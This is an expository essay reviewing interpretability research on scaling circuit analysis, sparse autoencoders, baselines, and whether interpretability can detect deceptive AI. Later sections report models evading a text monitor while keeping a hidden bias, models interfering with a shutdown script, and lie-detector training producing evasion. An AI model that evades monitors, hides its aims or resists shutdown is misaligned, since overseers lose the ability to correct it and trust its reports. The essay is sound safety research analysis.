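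In July 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Their paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studies how Chinchilla finds the letter of a multiple-choice answer once it has identified the right answer text. It does not try to explain how Chinchilla determines which answer is right.

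The basic tools still worked. The team could trace which components affected the output and swap activations between runs, and they found a fairly small set of heads and neuron blocks that produced the answer letter. Working out what those heads represented was much harder. Some seemed to use a feature for an item's place in a list, such as second or third. This explained their behaviour reasonably well when the answers were labelled A to D, but only partly when the labels were random letters.

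Hendrycks and Hiscott later counted this result among the field's disappointments, but it seems more informative than that. Critics could no longer say that circuit analysis couldn't be run on a large model. However, the team couldn't fully explain a step that a schoolchild would find easy.

OpenAI had instead tried to reduce human labour. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues published *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, which introduced the scoring procedure that Cunningham's team soon borrowed for dictionary features. In the original version, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons and predicted their activations from those descriptions.

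The OpenAI team ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons in the neuron blocks of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Human contractors' descriptions also scored poorly, so GPT-4's skill was not the only problem. Many of the neurons were polysemantic, and a short description of a neuron with several meanings was unlikely to score well. The technique also worked less well on larger models.

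### Dictionaries for commercial models

Sparse autoencoders produced features that were easier to label. Anthropic had studied the method closely only on a one-layer model when it wrote, in October 2023, that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. Seven months later, Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

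Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When they forced it to a high value, the model began claiming to be the bridge. Other features responded to flattery, deception and flaws in computer code. The team had clearly found features in a large model, and changing them had effects that made sense.

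Coverage was much weaker. Each dictionary left up to 35 per cent of the variance in that layer's activations unexplained. In the largest one, about 65 per cent of the features never activated in the team's sample. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Anthropic said that finding a full set of features with this method would take far more computation than training the model had.

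OpenAI's equivalent study addressed Greenblatt's objection in almost exactly his terms. In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they passed GPT-4's activations through it, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. This comparison makes the autoencoder look much worse than a percentage of variance would.

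### Tracing one answer at a time

A dictionary lists features without saying how the model uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for connecting them, along with the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's neuron blocks, made of about 30 million sparsely active features.
2. They run a prompt, keep the attention patterns as they were in the original model, and add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
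3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and delete the minor connections.
4. They group and label what is left. The result is called an attribution graph.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to Austin. When the team swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. So the model was taking an intermediate step that it never wrote down. The team found from other graphs that Claude chose a rhyming word before writing the line leading up to it.

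This work went well beyond GPT-2 small, in both the size of the model and the range of things explained. But Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even those graphs capture only part of the computation. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it cannot show why a head attended to particular tokens, which was most of what Wang's team had set out to explain. A person also needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

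### What people had expected

Segerie's doubts about dictionary learning proved too strong, as he later admitted. Within about a year, the field's tools had produced intelligible results from a commercial model, so anyone who concluded from the state of the field in 2023 that they never would was wrong. Anthropic's forecast about engineering was only half right. The engineering worked, but the team then faced two further problems. More engineering might solve the problem of cost, but it probably won't settle what a complete list of features would contain.

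Casper's forecast held up well against the results to spring 2025 because he had specified "thorough". Shlegeris's broader view, that researchers would not produce very faithful explanations of any model beyond a toy, also held up well. Redwood Research had been optimistic about scaling causal scrubbing to larger models and had expected it to be a big part of its future work, but that forecast proved wrong almost immediately.

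The prediction about labour is harder to judge. Casper had expected that inventing hypotheses would be hard to automate, and one of his readers had hoped that human work would at least grow much more slowly than the models. Attribution graphs partly bear out the reader's hope. Software now produces a first draft of the explanation, and a person spends a few hours on a prompt to Claude, less than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn spent on either toy network. But they were explaining a network's behaviour on every input, while a graph explains one answer. The work now grows with the number and length of the prompts, which is a problem for anyone who needs to know what a model will do on prompts nobody has tried.

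The obvious remedy is to have AI systems interpret the graphs as well, but it is hard to test whether they can. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the GPT-2 circuit group by group and refers to the heads usually reported for it. GPT-5 had evidently learned this from the literature, since it mentioned published replications and credited the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood. An AI that describes this circuit correctly may only be remembering it. Researchers still keep returning to the circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looks for the features that accompany GPT-2 small's mistakes, uses the same task because the answers are easy to score and there are earlier findings to compare with. Those reasons are sensible, but choosing tasks this way can leave a field knowing one small model much better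 than any other.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* suggests that even the well-studied circuits were unfinished. In formal statistical tests of published circuits, removing a fifth of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they matched the model.

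## Did the tools do better than simpler methods?

A method can scale to a large model and still fail Casper's test of doing better than the alternatives. Several teams, including his own, compared interpretability tools with simpler methods.

### Generated images against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether generated images like those in Olah's *Feature Visualization* help people predict what a network will do. They used InceptionV1, the network with the curve and car detectors, and asked about its feature maps, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture.

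Participants saw reference images for a feature map and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either generated or photographs that activated the map strongly. The team included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with generated images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With generated images they were also less confident, and took about 3.7 seconds longer to reach a correct answer. Experts did no better than other people. People still did better with photographs when the team used feature maps picked for being easy to interpret, where one would expect generated images to do best.

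The test favoured photographs in one way, because the pictures people had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose them because people who use explanations in practice need to predict how a network will respond to real inputs. Their result is good evidence about prediction, but weaker evidence about whether a generated image can show which aspect of a photograph a neuron responds to. One of Casper's readers had defended generated images on the grounds that they can show this.

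### Finding planted trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier. Four used a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley emoji that made the network classify the image as a bullfrog. Four used a visual style, such as wood grain, and four used an ordinary object, such as a fork, which made the network classify the image as a cicada about 31 per cent of the time. Because the team knew every trigger, it could check whether an explanation was correct.

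The team first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. It made the task easy by giving the tools pictures that contained the trigger patch, which a real investigator would probably not have. Most of the tools still struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using any information about the network.

Nine other tools generate images from scratch, so they can in principle reveal a trigger that nobody has a picture of. The team split 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. People picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The better tools helped, but none led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for the visual styles. Images made from the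 network's inner neurons were less helpful than images made from the output neuron for the wrong label. People who saw images from all nine tools did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin.

The three best tools all came from Casper and his collaborators, who had also designed the test. All three draw on research into attacks that fool networks, so their success does little to show that studying neurons is useful.

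Casper and colleagues doubted that failing their test was strong evidence against a tool, because they had used only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions. But they also noted that trojans may be easier to find than real faults, since a network learns the link between trigger and answer unusually strongly. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier. Poor scores on an easy test are a bad sign for these tools, but the test did not include circuit analysis, which was by then the main work in mechanistic interpretability.

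### Locating a fact and editing it

Mechanistic research had a better claim to usefulness in model editing. Kevin Meng and colleagues had developed a way of locating facts in a language model, called causal tracing, and used it to design an editing method called ROME. Causal tracing works like this:

1. Researchers give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of", and it assigns a probability of 92.3 per cent to "Seattle".
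2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1 per cent.
3. They copy the activations of a few layers from the first run into the second. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

Meng's team found that the effects were largest, on average, in fairly early layers. ROME replaces a fact with a new one by changing the weights of one such layer. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

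In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. Edits at layer 6 did not work better for the facts that tracing placed there. The correlation between the tracing results and editing success at that layer was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

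ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so its edits seldom failed and tracing may have had almost nothing left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained much less on average, which left more room for tracing to help, yet tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in edit success.

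"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concluded that a better understanding of how a model works may not show people how to change it. The paper did not dismiss causal tracing, which had revealed that the last token of the subject's name matters for recalling a fact. The editing method ROME does work better when it targets that token. But the paper argued that tracing shows where a model carries information, which isn't necessarily where an edit will work best.

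If edits work nearly everywhere in a model, a successful edit is useful in itself but is weak evidence that the explanation behind it is true. This is a problem for both critics and advocates of interpretability, because many researchers had tested their explanations by editing the part they thought responsible, and Casper had recommended guided edits as a test.

### How an intervention can work for the wrong reason

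Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can have exactly the expected effect while misleading the person who makes it. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three numbers and then into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input. The signal travels through h₃. The network also copies x into h₁, but nothing uses that copy. The middle number, h₂, would affect the output, but it is always zero.

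Suppose a researcher runs the network on 5 and then on 1. During the second run, they replace the activation along one direction, an equal mix of h₁ and h₂, with its value from the first run. This changes the second run's numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The replacement uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, a route that the network never uses, but the result makes it look as if the researcher has found where the network stores its input.

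Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task in which the model has to choose "Mary" over "John". They looked for a direction that represents which name comes first in the sentence. They searched a block of ordinary neurons in layer 8, although Wang's team had found that this block contributed little to the task. They also searched the residual stream at the same layer, which carries information from the heads that detect the repeated name to the heads that copy the answer. The percentages below show how much the model's preference for the right name fell on average when they swapped in activations from a sentence with the names in the other order. A negative figure means that the preference grew.

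| What they swapped | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Only the direction found by a search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping a single direction in the neuron block removed nearly half of the preference, although swapping the whole block removed none of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the team took away a part of the direction that has no influence on the output by itself. This should have made little difference if the model really used the direction, and it did make little difference in the residual stream.

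The neuron block might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues thought this implausible, because nearly every such block between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair. Their result also suggests why Hase's team found that edits work in the wrong layers. They showed that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so an edit might replace a fact by switching on an unused route, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

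### Patterns in random directions

Reading the text that activates a neuron can be misleading too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, the top sentences began with dates and described events. In novels, they were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

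Bolukbasi and colleagues then read the ten most activating sentences for other neurons. Both of their readers found a pattern in 80 per cent of these sets, compared with 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. But the readers also found patterns in 82 per cent of sets chosen with random directions, which nobody had any reason to think BERT used, so finding a pattern was weak evidence that a neuron was meaningful. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

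The team argued that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the pattern changes with the collection. It found that some words become steadily more or less frequent along certain neurons, so it did not conclude that directions in BERT are meaningless. It advised researchers to test every interpretation on more than one collection.

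### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. Some places matched by chance because the researchers tested so many and didn't correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These methods include maps of important pixels, probes, sparse autoencoders and some kinds of circuit discovery.

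The paper recommends running the same analysis on many randomised copies of a network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

A small p means randomised copies rarely do as well as the trained network. With 100 copies, p can't be lower than about 0.01.

In one experiment, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish trained BERT from 100 random versions. The classifiers' success alone therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. Even a random network turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, and a classifier can probably learn which patterns go with bad reviews.

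Other findings partly held up against comparisons with randomised models. Classifiers that identified parts of speech did significantly better on trained BERT than on a randomised version, but only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the numbers that represent place names already contain a lot of information about latitude and longitude before the first layer processes them. The trained model's later layers still represented location significantly better than randomised layers did. Comparing a trained model with a randomised one can therefore show how much of a result comes from what the model has learned, which a comparison with guessing cannot do.

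The paper considers the harder problem that several explanations may fit equally well. Its example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher disables B, the network still works, so A seems to be the circuit. If the researcher disables A instead, B seems to be the circuit. Both explanations pass the usual test perfectly, and choosing the smaller circuit doesn't help because they are the same size. The researcher has to set A and B to different values one at a time to see that the network uses both.

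Differences in method can also cause real disagreements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

By 2025, sparse autoencoders were the field's main hope for practical tools. Researchers usually compared them with linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations. Engineers train a probe on labelled examples, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless, and can train a similar classifier on a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations.

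In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of how well the two methods detected harmful intent in users' prompts. They were most interested in performance on unfamiliar prompts. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a summary of their work, explains that they had expected the autoencoder to help because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. They tested this on new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

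The sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probes, which performed almost perfectly and needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. But linear probes also read a model's activations, so the result isn't an argument against looking inside models. A probe can show that a model represents something without showing how the model uses it, though knowing what the model represents may be enough to catch harmful prompts.

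In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders in difficult conditions where they ought to have an advantage. Autoencoders did better than simpler methods on some datasets. But when the team added them to a set of ordinary methods and kept whichever method worked best, the results did not consistently improve. Autoencoders also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, until the team got similar results with simpler methods.

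*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says the researchers had really wanted autoencoders to do better than simpler methods. It reports that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, but the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. This finding also makes earlier successes less impressive, because success on a task is weak evidence for a complicated method if a simple one can do the task too.

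Other researchers have reported better results for autoencoders as classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that these results need not contradict Kantamneni's. One of the positive studies, by Gallifant and colleagues, compared autoencoders with a baseline that used only the last token's activations. Kantamneni's team found that when autoencoders combined information from many tokens, their apparent advantage shrank once the baseline could do the same. The survey says this does not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in how they selected features and trained classifiers.

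### Steering, and a partial recovery

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to change what a model writes, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that a feature could affect a model's output, but not that an engineer should prefer it to other methods. For many concepts, an engineer can simply tell the model to write about them. Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that even simple baselines were better than sparse autoencoders at steering a model towards a chosen concept.

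In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that Wu's team had underrated autoencoders. They used their own supervised method to choose and label the features, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. They called their paper a partial rebuttal. Their results suggest that some of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong features or labelling them poorly, which researchers can improve. But the method still didn't beat LoRA, and its need for supervision makes autoencoders less appealing, since they were supposed to find concepts without any labels.

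### What the contests leave out

Someone who shares Ngo's view of science could object that these contests favor whatever is useful soonest. Hase's result gives the objection some support, because people learned something from causal tracing about how models recall facts, even though it didn't help them choose which layer to edit. A tool that performs worse than a probe today might also help researchers understand models well enough to build better tools later.

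But several of the tests measured understanding directly. Borowski's participants had to predict what a part of a network would respond to, and Bolukbasi's team checked whether an interpretation held up on new text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment on artificial data with known true features. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The low recovery rate should worry someone who wants understanding for its own sake at least as much as it worries an engineer. The share of variance explained, which researchers often report for large models, is therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the features that matter.

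A better objection is that most of the comparisons involved concepts that people had already named. Engineers can train a probe to detect harmful prompts because they have examples of them. They have no examples of a danger that nobody has thought of, but an autoencoder might produce a feature for it without any. Casper's trojan study came closer to testing this kind of discovery, although his participants had a list of eight options and the tools were not autoencoders. Kantamneni's search for misleading correlations came closer still, but simpler methods did about as well as autoencoders in that test.

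## Could interpretability find a model that hides its aims?

Many people took up interpretability because they feared deceptive alignment, but this is also the danger engineers are least likely to have examples of. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie claimed that no method available in 2023 came close to detecting it, and that there were reasons to doubt later methods would do much better. He did not claim that detection was impossible, but he thought that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a GPT-style model deceiving people, the company would probably have done so mainly by prompting the model.

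Segerie also noticed that many of the methods he reviewed need something observable to start from. To find the neurons responsible for a bias, for example, researchers start with a difference in the model's outputs and then search for its cause. A deceptively aligned model produces no such difference while it behaves well, so researchers would first need a way to measure deception, and Segerie knew of none.

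### Hubinger's eight levels

Segerie judged the field's progress by a scale from Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), which lists eight abilities that researchers might acquire. Hubinger wanted these abilities because developers without them would have to get the inner structure of a powerful model right on the first try, and he was very sceptical that people could do that with almost anything.

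The scale depends on a distinction between best-case and worst-case understanding. For best-case understanding, researchers pick a part of the model, such as one attention head, and work out what it does. For worst-case understanding, they have to answer a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere. Ruling out deceptive alignment requires worst-case understanding, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that testers can't simulate.

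| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model, one at a time |
| 2 | Understand how those parts develop during training |
| 3 | Train a part to have a property that their tools measure, without the tools becoming misleading |
| 4 | Tell whether something exists anywhere in a model, if the model is not deceptive |
| 5 | Explain how and why it developed during training, if the model is not deceptive |
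| 6 | Reliably train a whole model to have or lack a property, as long as it never becomes deceptive |
| 7 | Detect deception as it develops, even if the model is trying to hide it |
| 8 | Train the deception away |

Segerie wrote that researchers had reached only level 2, had already gotten negative results at level 4, and would get some means of fighting deception only at levels 7 and 8. Level 2 was a generous estimate. Hubinger saw meaningful progress at level 2, chiefly in work on how induction heads form, but he thought completing level 1 would be a monumental undertaking. Even with Anthropic's attribution graphs, researchers had not completed level 1 by 2025.

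Segerie's summary also leaves out Hubinger's main hope. Hubinger called level 6 the tipping point at which he would start to believe solving alignment was within reach. Tools at that level don't work on a model that is already deceptive, but developers could use them earlier to keep a model from developing something that deception requires, which he called precursor checking. For example, a model that never plans far ahead has little reason to behave well now for the sake of a later opportunity, so developers might train it to have a short planning horizon and check that it does. This fails if deception can arise without the precursor. Hubinger acknowledged that a short horizon might not be enough, because a short-sighted model could still cooperate with future versions of itself.

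If tools that work only on honest models find nothing wrong, either the model is safe or it is deceptive and the tools have failed. Without precursor checking, developers can't tell which unless they can detect deception (level 7).

Hubinger expected level 7 to be harder than level 6 because the tools would have to withstand the model itself, which might be as intelligent as a person, rather than gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. He guessed that people could learn to beat any lie detector that current neuroscience could build. But he also gave reasons for thinking the opposite. Researchers can observe a network's neurons much better than a brain's, and gradient descent has more direct access to a model's internals than the model does, along with far more computing power.

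### A model with no plan to find

In another post, *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022), Hubinger argues that a deceptively aligned model need not think about deception until it can act on it. Until then, the model may only have concluded that pleasing its overseers is a good way to gain influence while they are watching. Similarly, someone who would embezzle money if given the chance may never have planned to, so even a perfect record of their thoughts so far would not show a plan to steal.

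This is a serious problem for an audit that looks for deceptive plans before deployment. It is less of a problem for precursor checking, which looks for the conditions that make deception possible, or for a monitor that runs while people are using the model. If the model starts to reason about deception when an opportunity arises, the monitor might catch it then, although there may be little time and no second chance. Testers could also offer the model false opportunities, but these are less useful if it recognises them as tests.

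### Training against the detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a different argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022). Segerie quotes his summary: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A model penalised for deceptive thoughts can avoid the penalty by no longer having them or by evading the detector, and the penalty alone does not favour honesty.

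Researchers have since seen something like this happen. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to favour them without setting off the monitor. This monitor read the model's text, so the result is only indirect evidence about tools that read activations. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested lie detectors in training more directly, and found that they could make a model either honest or evasive (*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, 2025). A sufficiently accurate detector made honesty more likely, so evasion is not inevitable, though Yudkowsky was right about the danger.

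Developers can reduce the danger by using the detector only to decide which models to keep, and not in training. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are deceptive, and that the detector catches 80 per cent of them with no false alarms. The developers discard 16 models, and the deceptive share falls from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. Running the detector again won't help, because the four remaining deceptive models are the ones it missed. If the developers keep changing their training method until every model passes, they start to bring back the pressure that Yudkowsky described.

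### Deception without a deceptive part

Segerie also cited *Deep Deceptiveness*, in which Nate Soares argues that a system can be deceptive even if none of its parts is. The deception can come from how those parts interact with one another and with the outside world while the system pursues a goal.

Segerie used Soares's argument in his case against enumerative safety, and it counts equally against searching for a single deception feature. It is a weaker objection to a classifier that reads many activations at once, which could in principle respond to a combination of parts that look harmless separately. But the classifier would need examples of that combination to learn from, and it might miss a process that runs partly outside the network. Soares's argument is theoretical, so it shows how detection might fail but not how often real models would be deceptive in this way.

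### Deception as a kind of trojan

Casper saw deception as less of a special case than many of his colleagues did. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, he grouped it with other failures as "insidious misalignment". In each, a trigger that developers are unlikely to find makes the model act against their interests, and a substantial amount of the network's inner circuitry is probably involved. Trojans also fit this description fairly well. Casper concluded that fixing these failures and fixing trojans were very similar, though not identical, technical problems, and that mechanistic interpretability was not the only way to do it. He thought latent adversarial training was a neglected alternative.

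The comparison gives researchers something to test, since they can plant trojans themselves. It also makes the poor scores in Casper's own trojan benchmark more worrying. But success with trojans may be less informative than failure. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger phrase appeared. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that very simple probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. Smith and colleagues ask whether those models were acting strategically or had only learned a reflex. If it was a reflex, a probe that detects it might not detect deception by a model that reasons about what its overseers believe.

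### Reading what the model writes

Segerie preferred to read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, but Hubinger doubted that a deceptive model would reveal itself there. This approach became much more practical once companies began selling reasoning models, which write at length before they answer.

In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda described models that had interfered with a shutdown script while working through a set of maths problems. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation. A colleague of Nanda's began by reading the models' reasoning. They sometimes argued that they couldn't finish the problems if someone shut them down, and sometimes guessed that the shutdown script was the real puzzle. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. The team had been ready to use more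 elaborate interpretability methods but didn't need them.

This supports Segerie's advice to try simple methods first. But these models were confused and had no apparent reason to hide their reasoning, so the case doesn't resolve Hubinger's doubt about a model that has something to hide.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading even when nobody suspects deceit. In another study that Nanda described, researchers asked models to compare two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and then asked again with the order reversed. Some models contradicted themselves and supported each answer with an argument that never mentioned the order. Nanda thought it was too strict to demand that the reasoning always reflect what happens inside the model. He cared more about whether a model could do something difficult, such as sabotaging code, without writing down any of its plan.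 He called monitoring written reasoning very convenient but very fragile.

The way companies train reasoning models is one reason to think that reading a model's written reasoning is a fragile way to find hidden aims. *o1 is a bad idea*, a post about OpenAI's first such model, points out that when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, the text was in some sense how it reached its answer. The training of o1 rewards any text that leads to better answers, whether or not it means what it seems to mean, so a model could in principle develop a language of its own.

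A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) thought it reasonably likely that future models would reason in a form that people can't observe. The commenter's group, which designs safeguards for AI systems that may be untrustworthy, had basically assumed in all its research that nobody could read the model's reasoning. In November 2025 Smith and colleagues still considered Segerie's substitute, reading the model's written reasoning, a sound way to identify deception in current models, but warned that it might not be a complete solution for later ones.

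### Probes, and the problem of labels

Of the methods that read activations, probes have come closest to being practical deception detectors. In an early example from 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method for finding directions in a language model's activations that predict whether a statement is false. Segerie was unimpressed because the method barely did better than the model's own predictions and the team had not compared it with fine-tuning the model.

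Later probes did better. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, built linear probes for a 70-billion-parameter model. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses would trigger a false alarm, the probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers still thought this wasn't good enough for a robust defence.

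If deceptive responses are rare, most of the probe's alarms will be false. Suppose 100 of every million responses are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A developer could use a probe like this to pick out responses for a slower and more expensive check, but couldn't treat every alarm as proof of deceit. Nanda still thought probes were worth using. In the interview, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

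All these figures depend on correctly labelled test examples. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. They adapt a scale that biologists use for animal deception. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. The AI systems that worry people most would deceive the way the poker player does, but many test cases may be closer to the opossum's instinctive behavior.

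To tell whether a model deceives deliberately or out of habit, researchers have to see how its behaviour changes with the circumstances. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model by changing the prompt. It is also unclear whether the loan model planned to conceal its preference or acquired a habit of describing some applicants differently without representing why.

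Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. Language models are usually hard to provoke into deceiving anyone, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage it. A model that lies in such a scenario may only be playing a part, without intending to make anyone believe something false. Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe, so a model that contradicts something it said in another context may be sincere both times.

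Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, or collect cases of deception from ordinary use. They could also train models to deceive, or hope that a detector built on simple cases will work on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues think these approaches are valuable but probably not enough. A probe's high score on today's tests is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a scheming model. Most of the same problems apply to methods that only question the model, so they are not a reason to prefer those methods to probes.

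### An audit with a planted objective

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about labels by training an objective into a model themselves. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, described an exercise of this kind in March 2025. The researchers first taught a language model about faults in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those faults. The model went on to do other things that, according to what it had been taught, reward models would score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for.

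Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the objective, and searches of the training data. Amodei found the exercise encouraging for interpretability because some teams had made good use of its tools.

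The exercise showed that people could find a hidden objective they had not planted themselves. It is much weaker evidence about how much they needed interpretability, because the three successful teams also had the training data. A developer auditing its own model would usually have that data too, but an outside auditor might not.

A planted objective may also be easier or harder to find than one that develops naturally. Casper and colleagues had suspected that planted trojans are easier to find than real faults. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* saw a possible bias in the other direction. Methods that rely only on a model's text had also looked powerful in this kind of experiment, but the researchers had put little effort into training the model to make a good impression. AI companies put far more care into a commercial model's personality, so its statements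 about itself may be less trustworthy. If so, experiments with planted objectives overstate how well questioning a model works compared with reading its internals.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. By May 2025 he had changed his mind. He agreed that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but he thought people were demanding a rigour from behavioural tests that interpretability couldn't provide either. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he did not expect any existing line of research to achieve this for superintelligent systems.

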